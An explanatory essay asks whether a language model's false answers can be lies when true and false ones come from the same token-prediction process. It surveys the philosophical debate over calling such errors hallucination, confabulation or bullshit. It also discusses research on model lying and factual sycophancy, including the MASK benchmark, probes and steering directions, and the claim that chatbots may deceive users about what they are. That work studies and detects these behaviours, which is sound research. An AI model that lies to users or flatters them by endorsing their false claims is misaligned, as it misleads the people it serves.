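# Do AI errors lack mental states because right and wrong answers come from the same process?

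## What does the argument say?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce both true and false statements, and both read equally well. Suppose a user asks one for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, and it answers "Sydney". There are at least four ways to describe what happened. The model may have made a mistake, because Sydney is the larger and more famous city and whatever the model learned from its training text points there. It may have guessed, without reliable information, because "Sydney" was a plausible word. It may have lied, which would mean that it held the information that Canberra is the capital and answered "Sydney" to make the user believe otherwise. Or, if the user had written "I'm pretty sure it's Sydney", the model may have deferred to the user.

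The user sees the same word in all four cases. The descriptions differ over what lay behind the word, and whether anything mental can lie behind a model's words at all is an open question. One argument, which recurs in philosophical writing about chatbots, would dispose of the lie without settling that question first. Its usual starting point is that a model has no special procedure for producing falsehoods. In numbered steps, this same-mechanism argument runs:

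1. A language model produces its true and its false statements by one and the same process.
2. Two statements can differ in the mental states behind them only if the processes that produced them differ.
3. So a model's false statements do not differ mentally from its true ones.
4. So no false statement from a model is a lie, a case of knowing better, or an attempt to mislead.

Premise 1 is about the process that produces answers, and a single reply can illustrate it. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), a paper on training methods, prints a small model's answer about the capital of Australia. The answer correctly begins with Canberra, but then wrongly describes it as the country's largest city, on the northern coast, with more than 3 million people. (Canberra is an inland city in the south-east with roughly half a million people.) The answer then correctly places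 the Australian parliament there. The same program produced both the true and the false statements by running the same loop.

Premise 2 comes from philosophy and rests on the idea that lying takes an extra step. A woman who lies about where she was last night has the truth in mind and puts something else in its place, which she doesn't do when she simply reports where she was. If two statements came about in exactly the same way, one can't involve an extra step that the other lacks.

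The step from (3) to (4) relies on a comparison with the correct answer. When a model answers "Canberra" to an ordinary question, nobody supposes that it is lying or hiding what it knows. If "Sydney" comes from the same states as "Canberra", whatever those are, then "Sydney" is not a lie either. Taken literally, the four lines deny only that false answers have special mental states behind them, which leaves open whether models have mental states at all. Of the four descriptions of the Sydney answer, the argument is compatible with the mistake and the guess. It rules out the lie and any deference in which the model has registered the user's error and goes along with it anyway.

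### How a model produces an answer

In *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "So long and thanks for", the model in their example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Such a system can also write. It chooses a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

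To answer the question about Australia, software first joins it to any standing instructions from the developer and cuts the combined text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has an index number, and each index number has an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers that represents the token inside the network. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, where the network multiplies and adds them in ways set by training. The last layer produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next, until the model produces a special end-of-response token.

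The difference between a model's weights and its activations matters for what "the same process" means. The weights are numbers set by training, and they stay fixed while the model answers. Llama 3.1 405B has about 405 billion trained numbers, nearly all of them weights. The activations are the numbers that the network computes from a particular text on its way to the scores, so they change with every input. If a user adds "I'm pretty sure it's Sydney", the extra words change the activations, and therefore the scores, without changing the weights. Jurafsky and Martin point out that whatever a model picks up from a conversation in this way is lost when the conversation ends.

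The last step, picking a token, usually involves chance. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that makes the choice more or less random. Take invented scores of 2 for "Canberra" and 1 for "Sydney", with every other token far behind. At a temperature of 1, "Canberra" comes out about 73% of the time and "Sydney" about 27%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts Sydney's share to 12%, and raising it to 2 lifts the share to 38%. So the same weights, the same question and the same activations can yield the right answer on one try and the wrong one on the next. No other case fits premise 1 so literally.

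Something like this happens in practice. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Not every wrong answer comes from a close draw, because a model may give "Sydney" by far the highest score and then produce it nearly every time.

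Developers set the weights in two phases. In the first, pretraining, they run the model over a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and have it predict each next token. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that came next in the text more likely, whether or not the text is true. The model still learns many facts from billions of these corrections, because "The capital of Australia is" is usually followed by "Canberra".

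Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. It begins with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to predict good responses to questions and requests. Next, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The preferred answer is not always true. Jurafsky and Martin reprint a pair from a published dataset about whether ketchup counts as a smoothie, in which the preferred answer includes the false statement that Americans call all bottled processed foods "smoothies". A further stage rewards the model for correct answers to tasks that can be checked, such as mathematics problems.

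All this changes the weights, and therefore what the model tends to output, but the loop that generates the text stays the same. It still produces one token at a time, including in the long reasoning that current models often write out before an answer. Jurafsky and Martin write that "it's all just predicting tokens", whether the model is being trained, answering a question or following an instruction.

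### What would make the answer a lie

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition of lying. Under this definition, a liar must make a statement, believe it to be false, address it to another person, and intend that person to believe it.

Whether a statement is true is separate from whether its speaker is sincere, and the traditional definition of lying does not require the statement to be false. If George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, he is not lying even if the enemy has none. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner named Pablo Ibbieta wants to mislead his interrogators about where his comrade is hiding. He tells them the man is in the cemetery, believing he is elsewhere, but the man happens to be there. Ibbieta's statement is true, but he has lied according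 to the traditional definition.

Not everyone accepts the traditional definition of lying. *Lying and Deception*, a philosophy article, reports that several philosophers think a person can lie without intending to deceive anyone. Some AI research uses a looser definition for practical reasons. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), a model lies when it knows the right answer, has an incentive to give false information, and does so. The incentive can be a direct instruction to lie or another goal that a falsehood would serve. The scoring then checks only whether the answer is wrong. It does not check whether the model intends the reader to believe the falsehood, which the traditional definition requires.

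A belief, in the ordinary sense, is a state of taking something to be true, and it guides what its holder says and does. Knowledge also requires that the belief be true, and not by luck. To intend an outcome is to aim at it and choose one's actions to bring it about, so a speaker who intends to mislead chooses words because they will leave the hearer with a false belief.

The dispute is over how far these words fit a language model, and Jurafsky and Martin warn that "intend" and "understand" can suggest a kind of agency that models do not have. Two more neutral terms describe what researchers can measure. A truth estimate is an internal state of a model that varies with how likely a claim is to be true. Latent knowledge is information that a model holds internally but does not express in its answer. If a model answered "Sydney" while its activations clearly favoured "Canberra" as the true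 answer, that would be the nearest measurable thing to knowing better. An honest mistake would be a false answer that agrees with the model's truth estimate.

People usually call a model's false statements, or just the fluent and plausible ones, "hallucinations." Kalai and colleagues use the word for plausible falsehoods and note that this differs fundamentally from human perceptual hallucination. The textbook definition covers factually incorrect text in general, with an emphasis on invented people and facts. Both definitions describe the output and leave open what produced it. Some critics still dislike the word because it suggests a mind that sees things.

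Sycophancy broadly includes flattery and excessive agreement of every sort. The narrower behaviour that bears on lying is factual sycophancy, where a model endorses a user's false claim that it would reject if the user asked neutrally. In an example from Bajwa and Poesio's *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), a user claims to be a geography professor, says they believe Bishkek is in Germany and asks for the model's view. The sycophantic reply agrees, while the candid one places Bishkek in Kyrgyzstan. In 29% of the candid examples in their data, the user is right and the model agrees. These examples test whether a detector has learned only to spot agreement.

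### How researchers look inside a model

The four descriptions of the Sydney answer all fit the same output, so the output alone can't distinguish them. Researchers can get more evidence by varying the question and watching how the answer changes. They can also read the model's activations directly, in much more detail than they could measure a human speaker's brain activity.

Some of that work concerns attention heads, small components in every layer of the network. A head controls how much each token position draws on the others. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* describes heads as moving information between positions, after which another component of the layer does some computation on it. In "The capital of Australia is", a head might carry information from "Australia" to the final position, where the network scores candidates for the next token. Some heads have recognisable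 functions. Jurafsky and Martin describe heads that link a direct object to its verb, and others that link "her" to an earlier "she".

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations. To build one for truth, a researcher runs a model on many statements labelled true or false, records the activations at some layer, trains the classifier to predict the labels, and tests it on statements it has not met. The simplest version needs hardly any training. Take the average activations for each class, $\mu^+$ for examples with the property and $\mu^-$ for examples without it, and subtract:

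$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

The result is a direction in the space of activations. A new text with activations $x$ gets the score $\theta^\top x$, which measures how far the activations lie along that direction. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy experiment, the probe uses activations only from the model's reply. The experiment excludes activations from the user's false claim because a probe could score well on them just by detecting the falsehood.

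A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and they would use probes only to suggest hypotheses. Confirming a hypothesis requires a causal intervention, in which researchers change part of the internal computation and see whether the output changes. Such experiments are unusually clean because, as *Represented but misread* (2026) points out, researchers can repeat the computation with and without the change.

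One common intervention is steering, in which the researcher adds a multiple of a direction such as $\theta$ to the model's activations as it runs, without changing the weights. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) counts steering as a causal intervention because it alters a chosen variable in a controlled way and has predictable downstream effects. Bajwa and Poesio scale each direction so that adding it once moves the average candid example onto the average sycophantic one. If the replies then become more sycophantic, the direction has some causal role in producing them. However, the directions that best detect a behaviour are not always the best at steering it, as Bajwa and Poesio found for deception.

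Activation patching is a more targeted method, in which a researcher copies activations from one run of the model into another. For example, the researcher could run the model on a question about Canada's capital, save the activations at one layer and position, and insert them at the same place while the model processes the question about Australia. If the answer switches to "Ottawa", those activations carried the information about which country the question was about.

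Studies that use probes as detectors mostly report the AUROC, or "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a lie detector scores two lies at 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest answers at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The lie has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC measures only how well the detector ranks examples, so a detector with a perfect AUROC will still flag every honest answer if someone sets the threshold too low.

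Other studies fix a threshold and count correct verdicts, but plain accuracy can then be high even for a useless detector. If 90 answers out of 100 are honest, a detector that labels every answer honest is right 90% of the time and catches no lies. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the detector's success rates on each class, according to the *balanced_accuracy_score* page of the software library scikit-learn. Here the detector scores 100% on the honest answers and 0% on the lies, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

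Both scores measure how well a detector separates one particular pair of classes. A detector might separate true answers from false ones almost perfectly and still do no better than chance at separating lies from honest mistakes, which are all false answers.

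## Who makes the argument, and what do they conclude?

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, published the best-known version of the argument in June 2024. They mainly object to the word "hallucination". On some theories of perception, hallucination is an abnormal form of what happens in ordinary seeing. They argue that nothing abnormal happens in ChatGPT when it gives a false answer: "The very same process occurs when its outputs happen to be true." They object to "confabulation", a psychiatric term for filling a gap in memory with something false and believing it, for a similar reason. The word suggests that the model does something special when it is wrong, but on their account it predicts the next token every time.

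They also deny that ChatGPT lies, but for a different reason. They adopt the traditional definition of lying, which requires a liar to have some concern with the truth, if only to keep people from it. They say ChatGPT has no such concern, because its makers built it to produce convincing text, not to represent the world.

So the same-mechanism argument is only half of their case. They use the shared process to argue that errors are nothing special. They argue that errors are not lies because ChatGPT has no concern with truth, which would rule out lying even if it had a separate procedure for producing falsehoods.

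### Frankfurt's bullshitter

They prefer the word "bullshit", as the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined it in a 1986 essay. Fisher (2024), a philosopher at Cardiff University who replied to the Glasgow paper, illustrates Frankfurt's idea with a visiting politician who tells a crowd that the people are what make their town wonderful. He doesn't know whether this is true and doesn't care whether they believe it, as long as they think he is sincere. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, but this politician can ignore it. Frankfurt thought this indifference made bullshit a greater threat to the truth than lying.

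Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a blog post that shares its title with the Glasgow paper, quotes the passage where Frankfurt says that bullshit can be true. According to that passage, the bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to, rather than the facts or his beliefs about them. A student who bluffs through a question about a book they haven't read is still bluffing even if they happen to get the answer right.

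The same-process argument suits Hicks, Humphries and Slater, who want to call everything ChatGPT produces "bullshit". In *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a popular version of their case in Scientific American, they write that ChatGPT is "bullshitting even when it says true things". On this view, it would be bullshitting whether it named Canberra or Sydney as Australia's capital.

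Frankfurt was inconsistent about whether a bullshitter must be trying to deceive anyone. One of his examples is Fania Pascal, who told her friend Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had just been run over. It is hard to believe she meant to deceive him about knowing how such a dog feels. Hicks, Humphries and Slater therefore distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Soft bullshit is speech or text produced with indifference to its truth but without the intention to mislead anyone about the speaker's agenda. Hard bullshit is produced with the same indifference and with the intention to mislead people about that agenda.

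They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind, and they argue that this holds whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths, so it is indifferent to whether its statements are true. If it does have intentions, they are the ones its design would give it, which is to produce text like a human's rather than to convey the truth. A system built to produce likely text will still be right more often than chance, because true sentences are often likely ones. But good human bullshit also contains a fair amount of truth, which makes it convincing.

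Hicks, Humphries and Slater consider the objection that rocks, like ChatGPT, don't intend to convey the truth, yet nobody calls rocks bullshitters. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces meaningful sentences and appears to make statements of its own.

Fisher doubts that this is enough. Indifference may itself be a state of mind, in which case a mindless machine can't be indifferent. Even if it can be indifferent, Frankfurt's bullshitter says things, and saying something normally takes an intention to communicate. Wind in the trees, for example, can make a sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet.

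### The intention they allow

Whether ChatGPT also produces hard bullshit depends on whether it can intend to mislead people about its agenda. Hicks, Humphries and Slater think it does intend this in a robust, though perhaps not literal, sense, because it presents itself as a normal conversation partner with its own agenda when in many cases it has none.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater give two arguments that ChatGPT may have something like an intention to sound human. The first compares its training to artificial selection. Some philosophers explain what an animal's mental states are directed at by what selection favoured. If training favoured text that sounds human, then sounding human is ChatGPT's function, and perhaps something like its intention. The second argument uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as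 if it had beliefs and desires. They think that people will predict ChatGPT's behaviour badly if they treat it as wanting to tell the truth, and better if they treat it as trying to pass for a person.

They don't insist on any of this. Their fallback is that ChatGPT is a "bullshit machine" and that the bullshitter is the person using it, such as a student who hands in a generated essay without caring whether it is accurate. But they still accept that some mental descriptions could fit a language model. They reject "liar" but allow that it might intend to deceive users, though only about what kind of thing they are talking to.

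That concession makes the Glasgow paper's conclusion harder to defend. If training can give a model something like an intention, it matters what the training rewards, and the paper describes training almost entirely as next-word prediction. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, list factual accuracy among the aims of post-training, and post-training now includes direct rewards for correct answers. By the selection argument, a model trained this way has a function that partly concerns being right. ChatGPT also readily tells users that it is an AI program, which would be surprising if its aim were to pass for a person.

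### Earlier and simpler versions

The Glasgow philosophers draw on Chirag Shah and Emily Bender, who wrote in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, about using language models as search engines. Shah and Bender argued that nothing in the design of these models equips them for arithmetic or for reasoning about time. On their account, a model that gets such a question right has happened to combine the relevant strings from its training text, without reasoning. Similarly, it makes things up because it manipulates the form of language rather than starting with information and putting it into words. Shah and Bender are therefore claiming more than that one program produces both right and wrong answers, since on their view even the right answers are right by luck. Their description of the design is out of date, because developers have since trained models directly on mathematics. Experiments on a model's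 activations can test whether it holds information apart from the words it produces.

Other writers had called chatbots bullshitters before 2024. Bergstrom and Ogbunu (2023) wrote in *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting* that chatbots are not "breaking down, glitching out, or hallucinating" when they confidently assert false facts, which implies that they are working normally.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, wrote in December 2023 that hallucination is in some sense "all LLMs do" (LLM stands for large language model), in a passage that the programmer Willison (2023) copied to his blog. Karpathy called the models "dream machines". In his account, a user's prompt starts the dream, the model's hazy recollection of its training documents steers it, and the result is useful most of the time. People say "hallucination" only when the dream strays into something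 false. That looks like a bug, he argued, but the model is doing what it always does.

Karpathy argues against the idea that hallucination is a separate malfunction that someone could find and remove. He doesn't mention lying. His view is also less bleak than Shah and Bender's, because he treats a model's answers as hazy recollections. Someone who dimly remembers that Canberra is the capital of Australia still has some information, even if it sometimes comes out wrong.

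The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, comes closest to making the full argument. In *Humans versus Machines*, he responds to people who excuse chatbots' errors because humans make errors too. He attributes human falsehoods to lying, misremembering, failing to think, drugs and mental disorders. Language models' errors have a different source, he says, because all their output, "true or false", comes from one process of reconstructing which words are likely in a context. The process that lets a model generalise to new questions also produces its hallucinations, so even perfect training data would not eliminate them.

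Marcus says models don't lie, because they have no intentions, egos or financial interests. He uses the single process to support a different claim, that models don't know the difference between truth and falsehood. Here again, the denial of lying rests on a separate premise, and the shared process gives no reason to reject the view that models might have something like intentions.

Marcus adds that models never check facts and cannot check their own work. That claim applies to a model that answers immediately, but a chatbot that looks up a source before it replies, or writes out its working and corrects it, does some checking, however badly.

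Fisher defines "mindless bullshitting" without referring to mental attitudes. A system does it when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the content is true. By her standard, a model that simply generates one word after another is bullshitting, but one that checks its draft against outside sources is not, even if the sources are poor and the answer is false. Similarly, a person who repeats a mistake from a bad newspaper is not bullshitting.

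Her example is a question she asked ChatGPT in October 2023 about the time John Major, a former British prime minister, fell into a pond. She knew of no such event. ChatGPT described a garden party in the summer of 1992 and a soaked Major smiling. When she asked the same question in November, ChatGPT replied that there was no record of the incident. It seemed to her that the program had started to check its answers, but other users were still getting invented stories from similar questions. Random choice of tokens could also explain the two replies, so the example illustrates how a model that checks its answers would behave but doesn't show that ChatGPT had started doing so.

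Fisher also imagines, in a footnote, a system that assesses its drafts for truth and releases only the false ones. She says it would not be bullshitting and might be doing something akin to lying. An ordinary language model could write the drafts, working in the same way for each one. Whether the system's true and false sentences come from "the same process" would then depend on whether "process" means the writing alone or the whole system.

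### The same premise, opposite words

Hicks, Humphries and Slater conclude that no output is a hallucination, while Karpathy concludes that every output is one, though they hardly disagree about how a model works. KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS*, a trade-magazine column replying to Hicks, Humphries and Slater, sides with Karpathy. It argues that a hallucination is an experience that seems real to the person who has it, so somebody who points in panic at an imaginary deer in the road is not bullshitting. It compares a language model to a person who constantly hallucinates oases in a desert that sometimes has real ones. In *Chatbots Hallucinate Everything, Always*, Glassner compares saying that chatbots sometimes hallucinate to saying "Sometimes I eat pancakes" when you eat nothing else.

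The shared process can't show which of these views is correct. At most, it shows that true and false outputs belong in the same category, which could be hallucination, bullshit or even sincere assertion.

Those who prefer "confabulation" usually want to separate errors from correct answers after all. The journalist Benj Edwards proposed the word in 2023 because a model seems to fill gaps in its information with plausible words, and because people who confabulate have no intention to deceive. Joseph Thornton, a psychiatrist at the University of Florida, prefers it too. As AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?* reports, he finds it closer to clinical usage and less stigmatising for people who do hallucinate. (AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, relays a claim that a *New York Times* reporter first applied "hallucination" to chatbots in February 2023, but AI researchers were using the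 word for false model output by 2020.)

The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Hilarius Bookbinder argues in *Hallucination, bullshit, confabulation* that models possess facts about the world and that their answers are too systematic to be mere bullshit. On this view, errors come from joining up the bits of data the model has. A correct answer differs from a confabulated one because the model has the fact in the first case and is filling in for a missing one in the second. The blogger Scott Alexander similarly regards such errors as guesses. Hicks, Humphries and Slater would reply that the model predicts a token either way. That is true, but a student in an exam also writes one word after another, whether she remembers the answer or is filling a gap.

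### Rejecting all three words

Markus Pantsar and Regina Fabry, philosophers in Aachen and Sydney, would drop all three terms "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit". They base their argument on George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory of metaphor, not on the claim that right and wrong answers come from the same process. In that theory, a metaphor helps people understand one domain by mapping things from a more familiar domain onto it. Pantsar and Fabry identify three ways this can go wrong. The two domains may be too unlike, as in "snakes are just big worms", which leaves out that snakes can kill. There may be no workable mapping between them, as in "mathematics is poetry". Or the supposedly familiar domain may be unclear, as in "life is hell", since most people understand life better than hell.

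They argue that "hallucination" fails in all these ways. Researchers disagree about what hallucinations are. By most definitions, hallucinations are conscious perceptual experiences, and there is no evidence that chatbots have any. Hallucinations also belong to perception, while producing a sentence is a kind of action, so even a conscious chatbot that wrote something false would not be hallucinating.

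They argue that "confabulation" is just as hard to define, and that narrowing it to false memories solves that problem but the metaphor still doesn't fit chatbots. In the philosophy of memory, a person confabulates when they seem to remember an event from their own past that has no real connection to anything they experienced. A chatbot has no personal past of this kind. People also confabulate, largely unconsciously, to make sense of themselves and their lives, and nothing suggests that chatbots do.

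Pantsar and Fabry object that Hicks, Humphries and Slater's account of soft bullshit tacitly attributes human qualities to ChatGPT. Its definition mentions the speaker's "agenda", and the three describe ChatGPT as "engaged in the business" of producing statements, but Pantsar and Fabry reply that a chatbot has no agenda and doesn't engage in anything. They also argue that the case for hard bullshit fails to show that ChatGPT has the intention the definition requires. Dennett's stance shows only that people can usefully describe ChatGPT as having an intention. The appeal to what ChatGPT was built for concerns its developers instead, and the claim that they wish to deceive anyone is speculation.

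The distinction between having intentions and ascribing them is a good one, although Dennett would not make it so sharply. The complaint about unclear source domains is weaker, because people also disagree about the nature of memory, and engineers have still used the term "computer memory" successfully for decades.

Pantsar and Fabry suggest using "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" or "wrong" instead. They keep "mistake", which they tie to what developers want from a chatbot, including accuracy. Hicks, Humphries and Slater object even to "mistake" when it implies that the model was trying to get at the truth. Calling an answer "wrong" or "inaccurate" leaves open whether the model held the right answer, so these words don't help us choose among the four descriptions of the Sydney answer.

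The journal *Synthese* published the paper in 2026. In that version's abstract, Pantsar and Fabry name only hallucinating and bullshitting as the popular metaphors, while the 2024 draft also included confabulating. Their conclusion is the same, and they still ask what anyone would lose by giving up mental metaphors for chatbot mistakes.

Others have reached similar conclusions with simpler arguments. von Csefalvay (2025), in *Just noise in the neurons*, writes that a language model which gives a false answer has no cognitive defect and is "just wrong". Springer Nature Communities' *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a reply to the Glasgow paper, calls the charge of indifference a category mistake, like saying that a mathematical function is indifferent to its output. According to this reply, ChatGPT doesn't lie, bullshit, confabulate or hallucinate, because it is not an agent and has no beliefs.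 This goes further than Hicks, Humphries and Slater, but it assumes the point in dispute. A defender of machine beliefs can agree that a model computes probabilities for tokens and still argue that some of that computation could amount to a belief.

In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz extend the bullshit charge to how chatbots respond after an error. Chatbots routinely produce text in the form of an apology because humans say such things, and there are reasons to doubt that a chatbot is the kind of agent that can apologise. If that is right, "I'm sorry, the capital is Canberra" is poor evidence that the model knew the right answer when it gave the wrong one.

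### What hangs on the word

In 2023 a lawyer filed a brief prepared with ChatGPT, and most of the cases it cited did not exist. Saying that the program "hallucinated" them seems to put the fault on the program. Edwards warned that the word lets companies blame the model for output they should answer for. Hicks, Humphries and Slater share this worry and, in their Scientific American article, extend it to users. They say that treating the program as an agent may shift blame from the people who built it or relied on it. This is a fair warning about "hallucination", but it also applies to "bullshitter", which blames the program too.

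Pantsar and Fabry also think that "hallucination" feeds hype, because it implies that the system usually perceives the world correctly and occasionally slips. Landes (2025), in the essay *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, similarly complains that technology companies use the word as though something that normally works had gone wrong. Pantsar and Fabry suspect a commercial motive, since "hallucination" may sound better than "mistake" in a competitive market. They offer no direct evidence of this, but they note that OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the word could mislead people about the model, and kept using it.

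The claim with the most practical weight, made by Hicks, Humphries and Slater, is that developers tried to fix chatbots' errors by giving them better sources and failed. Better sources would be the obvious remedy if a chatbot were misperceiving the ones it had. Connecting ChatGPT to Wolfram Alpha, a program that does exact calculations, moderately improved its answers to simple mathematics questions, but errors remained common on problems with several steps. GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, often couldn't phrase a problem in a form that Wolfram Alpha accepted. Hicks, Humphries and Slater say this happens because the model writes a database query by the same process as a reply to a person, estimating what such a query looks like.

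Their evidence, from 2023, shows that connecting ChatGPT to Wolfram Alpha helps, though imperfectly. Fisher thinks ChatGPT stops bullshitting when it uses this connection, because a calculation then constrains what it tells the user. Experiments can test whether outside sources make a chatbot more accurate, and a developer can run them without deciding what to call the errors.

The authors differ most in what they still allow a model to do or to have:

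| Author | Main premise | What they deny | What they allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Bender | Models manipulate the form of language, and even their right answers are lucky combinations | Reasoning, and information that the model puts into words | Fluent text that is sometimes correct |
| Karpathy, quoted by Willison | A model does the same thing whether it is right or wrong | That hallucination is a separate malfunction | "Hallucination" for every output, and a hazy recollection of the training text |
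| Marcus | One statistical process produces everything, and models have no intentions or interests | Lying, and knowing true from false | Errors as a by-product of generalising |
| Hicks, Humphries and Slater | One process produces everything, and its design aims at convincing text | Hallucination, confabulation and lying | Soft bullshit, and perhaps an intention to pass for a normal speaker |
| Fisher | Plain text generation includes no check for truth | That language models must always bullshit | Mindless bullshitting, and something akin to lying in a system that releases only falsehoods |
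| Pantsar and Fabry | Chatbots lack perceptions, personal memories and agendas | Hallucination, confabulation and bullshit | "Factually incorrect", "inaccurate", "wrong" |
| Hilarius Bookbinder | Models possess facts and fill the gaps between them | That the errors are mere bullshit | Confabulation |

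## Does a shared process rule out a difference in mental state?

The same-mechanism argument works only if "process" means the same thing in its first two premises. Premise 1 is easy to accept when the process is the token-by-token loop behind every answer. Premise 2 is that two statements can differ mentally only if their processes differ. But a woman who lies about where she was last night uses the same brain, vocabulary and mouth as she would to tell the truth, and she is still lying. Premise 2 is therefore plausible only if "process" covers everything that went on in her as she spoke, including what she remembered and what she wanted her listener to think.

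### Four levels of sameness

Two answers can share a training objective, a set of weights, a route through the network, or the internal state that determines the answer. Sharing one of these doesn't guarantee sharing the next.

The training objective only sets a task. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) distinguishes describing the task a model solves from making a claim about the algorithm it uses. Yetman applies this to the charge by Emily Bender and colleagues that a language model haphazardly stitches together bits of language from its training data. The charge is trivially true if it only describes the task, but then it leaves the method open. If it is a claim about the algorithm, it means that the model draws its answers from something like a huge look-up table, and experiments can count against that.

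Yetman discusses one such experiment, in which Li and colleagues trained a model on transcripts of the board game Othello. The transcripts listed only the moves, without the rules or a description of the board. Li and colleagues then retrained the model on data that left out a quarter of the game tree, so many of the test positions were new to it. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, which a table of memorised positions could hardly do. The training objective would have been to predict the next move whether or not the model had memorised positions.

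The same weights can also carry out very different computations. A spreadsheet program adds up honest and fraudulent accounts with the same code, so even an auditor who knows the code well has to look at the entries. *Can LLMs Lie?* compares how a small Llama model processes a factual question with and without the words "Tell a lie" before it. The researchers applied the model's final scoring step to its earlier layers, which shows what word each layer would favour if the computation stopped there. When the model was told to lie about Australia's capital, candidate lies began to form in the middle layers, at the formatting tokens between the question and the reply. The weights were the same as for an honest answer, but the activations already differed before the reply began.

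Such differences also appear when nobody asks the model to lie. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had models reason about uncertain matters, such as whether a particular player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf. They sampled five pieces of reasoning for each case and repeatedly asked for a probability after each one. About half of the variation in the stated probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. So the same weights can produce quite different probabilities for the same case, depending on what the model has just written.

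Two answers can take the same route through the network and depend on different states. The same attention heads might retrieve the capital for questions about Canada and Australia, producing "Ottawa" for one and "Canberra" for the other. Two people can also reach the same sincere answer by different routes. One might remember that Canberra is the capital, while the other works it out from where the parliament sits. So if researchers found that a model's errors took a different route from its correct answers, that alone would not make the errors lies.

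Premise 1 is therefore true of the loop and the weights, but premise 2 is plausible only for the states that drive the answer, so the argument uses "process" in two different senses.

### Two comparisons

There is a second problem, which would remain even if the levels were sorted out. The argument compares true answers with false ones, but a charge of lying compares insincere answers with sincere ones. Suppose for the moment that a model has a truth estimate. Its answers then fall into four groups:

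| | The answer matches the truth estimate | The answer contradicts the truth estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **True answer** | Correct answer: the estimate favours Canberra and the model answers "Canberra" | Accidental truth: the estimate favours Sydney and the model answers "Canberra" |
| **False answer** | Honest mistake: the estimate favours Sydney and the model answers "Sydney" | Possible lie: the estimate favours Canberra and the model answers "Sydney" |

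Correct answers and honest mistakes should come from the same process, because an honest mistake happens when the normal way of answering starts from a bad estimate. Showing that they do is good evidence that those mistakes are honest, but it is not evidence about answers meant to deceive. Such answers can even be true, as when Sartre's prisoner lied and accidentally told the truth.

A lie requires a mismatch, but not every mismatch in the bottom right cell is a lie. A mismatch may also come from an unlucky random draw, or from a teacher asking the model to write wrong options for a multiple-choice test.

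*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, relies on the same distinction between honesty and accuracy. It attributes a belief to a model when the model's answers to several related questions agree, without examining the model's internals. It then judges whether the model is lying by comparing its statements with that belief instead of with the facts. Larger models pass the consistency check more often, so the method works better for them.

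### One formula, three kinds of answer

A small invented model shows how little a lie needs in the way of separate machinery. Let the probability that the model answers "Sydney" be

$$P(\text{Sydney}) = \sigma(p - t), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the truth estimate, in log-odds for Canberra over Sydney. A value of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1 for Canberra, and −2 means about 7 to 1 for Sydney. The other term, $p$, is pressure, meaning anything other than the estimate that pushes the answer towards "Sydney", such as a user's hint or an instruction to lie.

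| Truth estimate $t$ | Pressure $p$ | Probability of "Sydney" | What the usual answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.05 | A correct answer |
| −2 | 0 | 0.88 | A mistake |
| 3 | 5 | 0.88 | An override of a correct estimate |

The formula is the same in every row and has no special part for falsehoods. The mistake and the override produce "Sydney" equally often, so a user who sees only the answers can't tell them apart. Removing the pressure shows the difference, because the probability of "Sydney" then falls to 0.05 in the third row but stays at 0.88 in the second.

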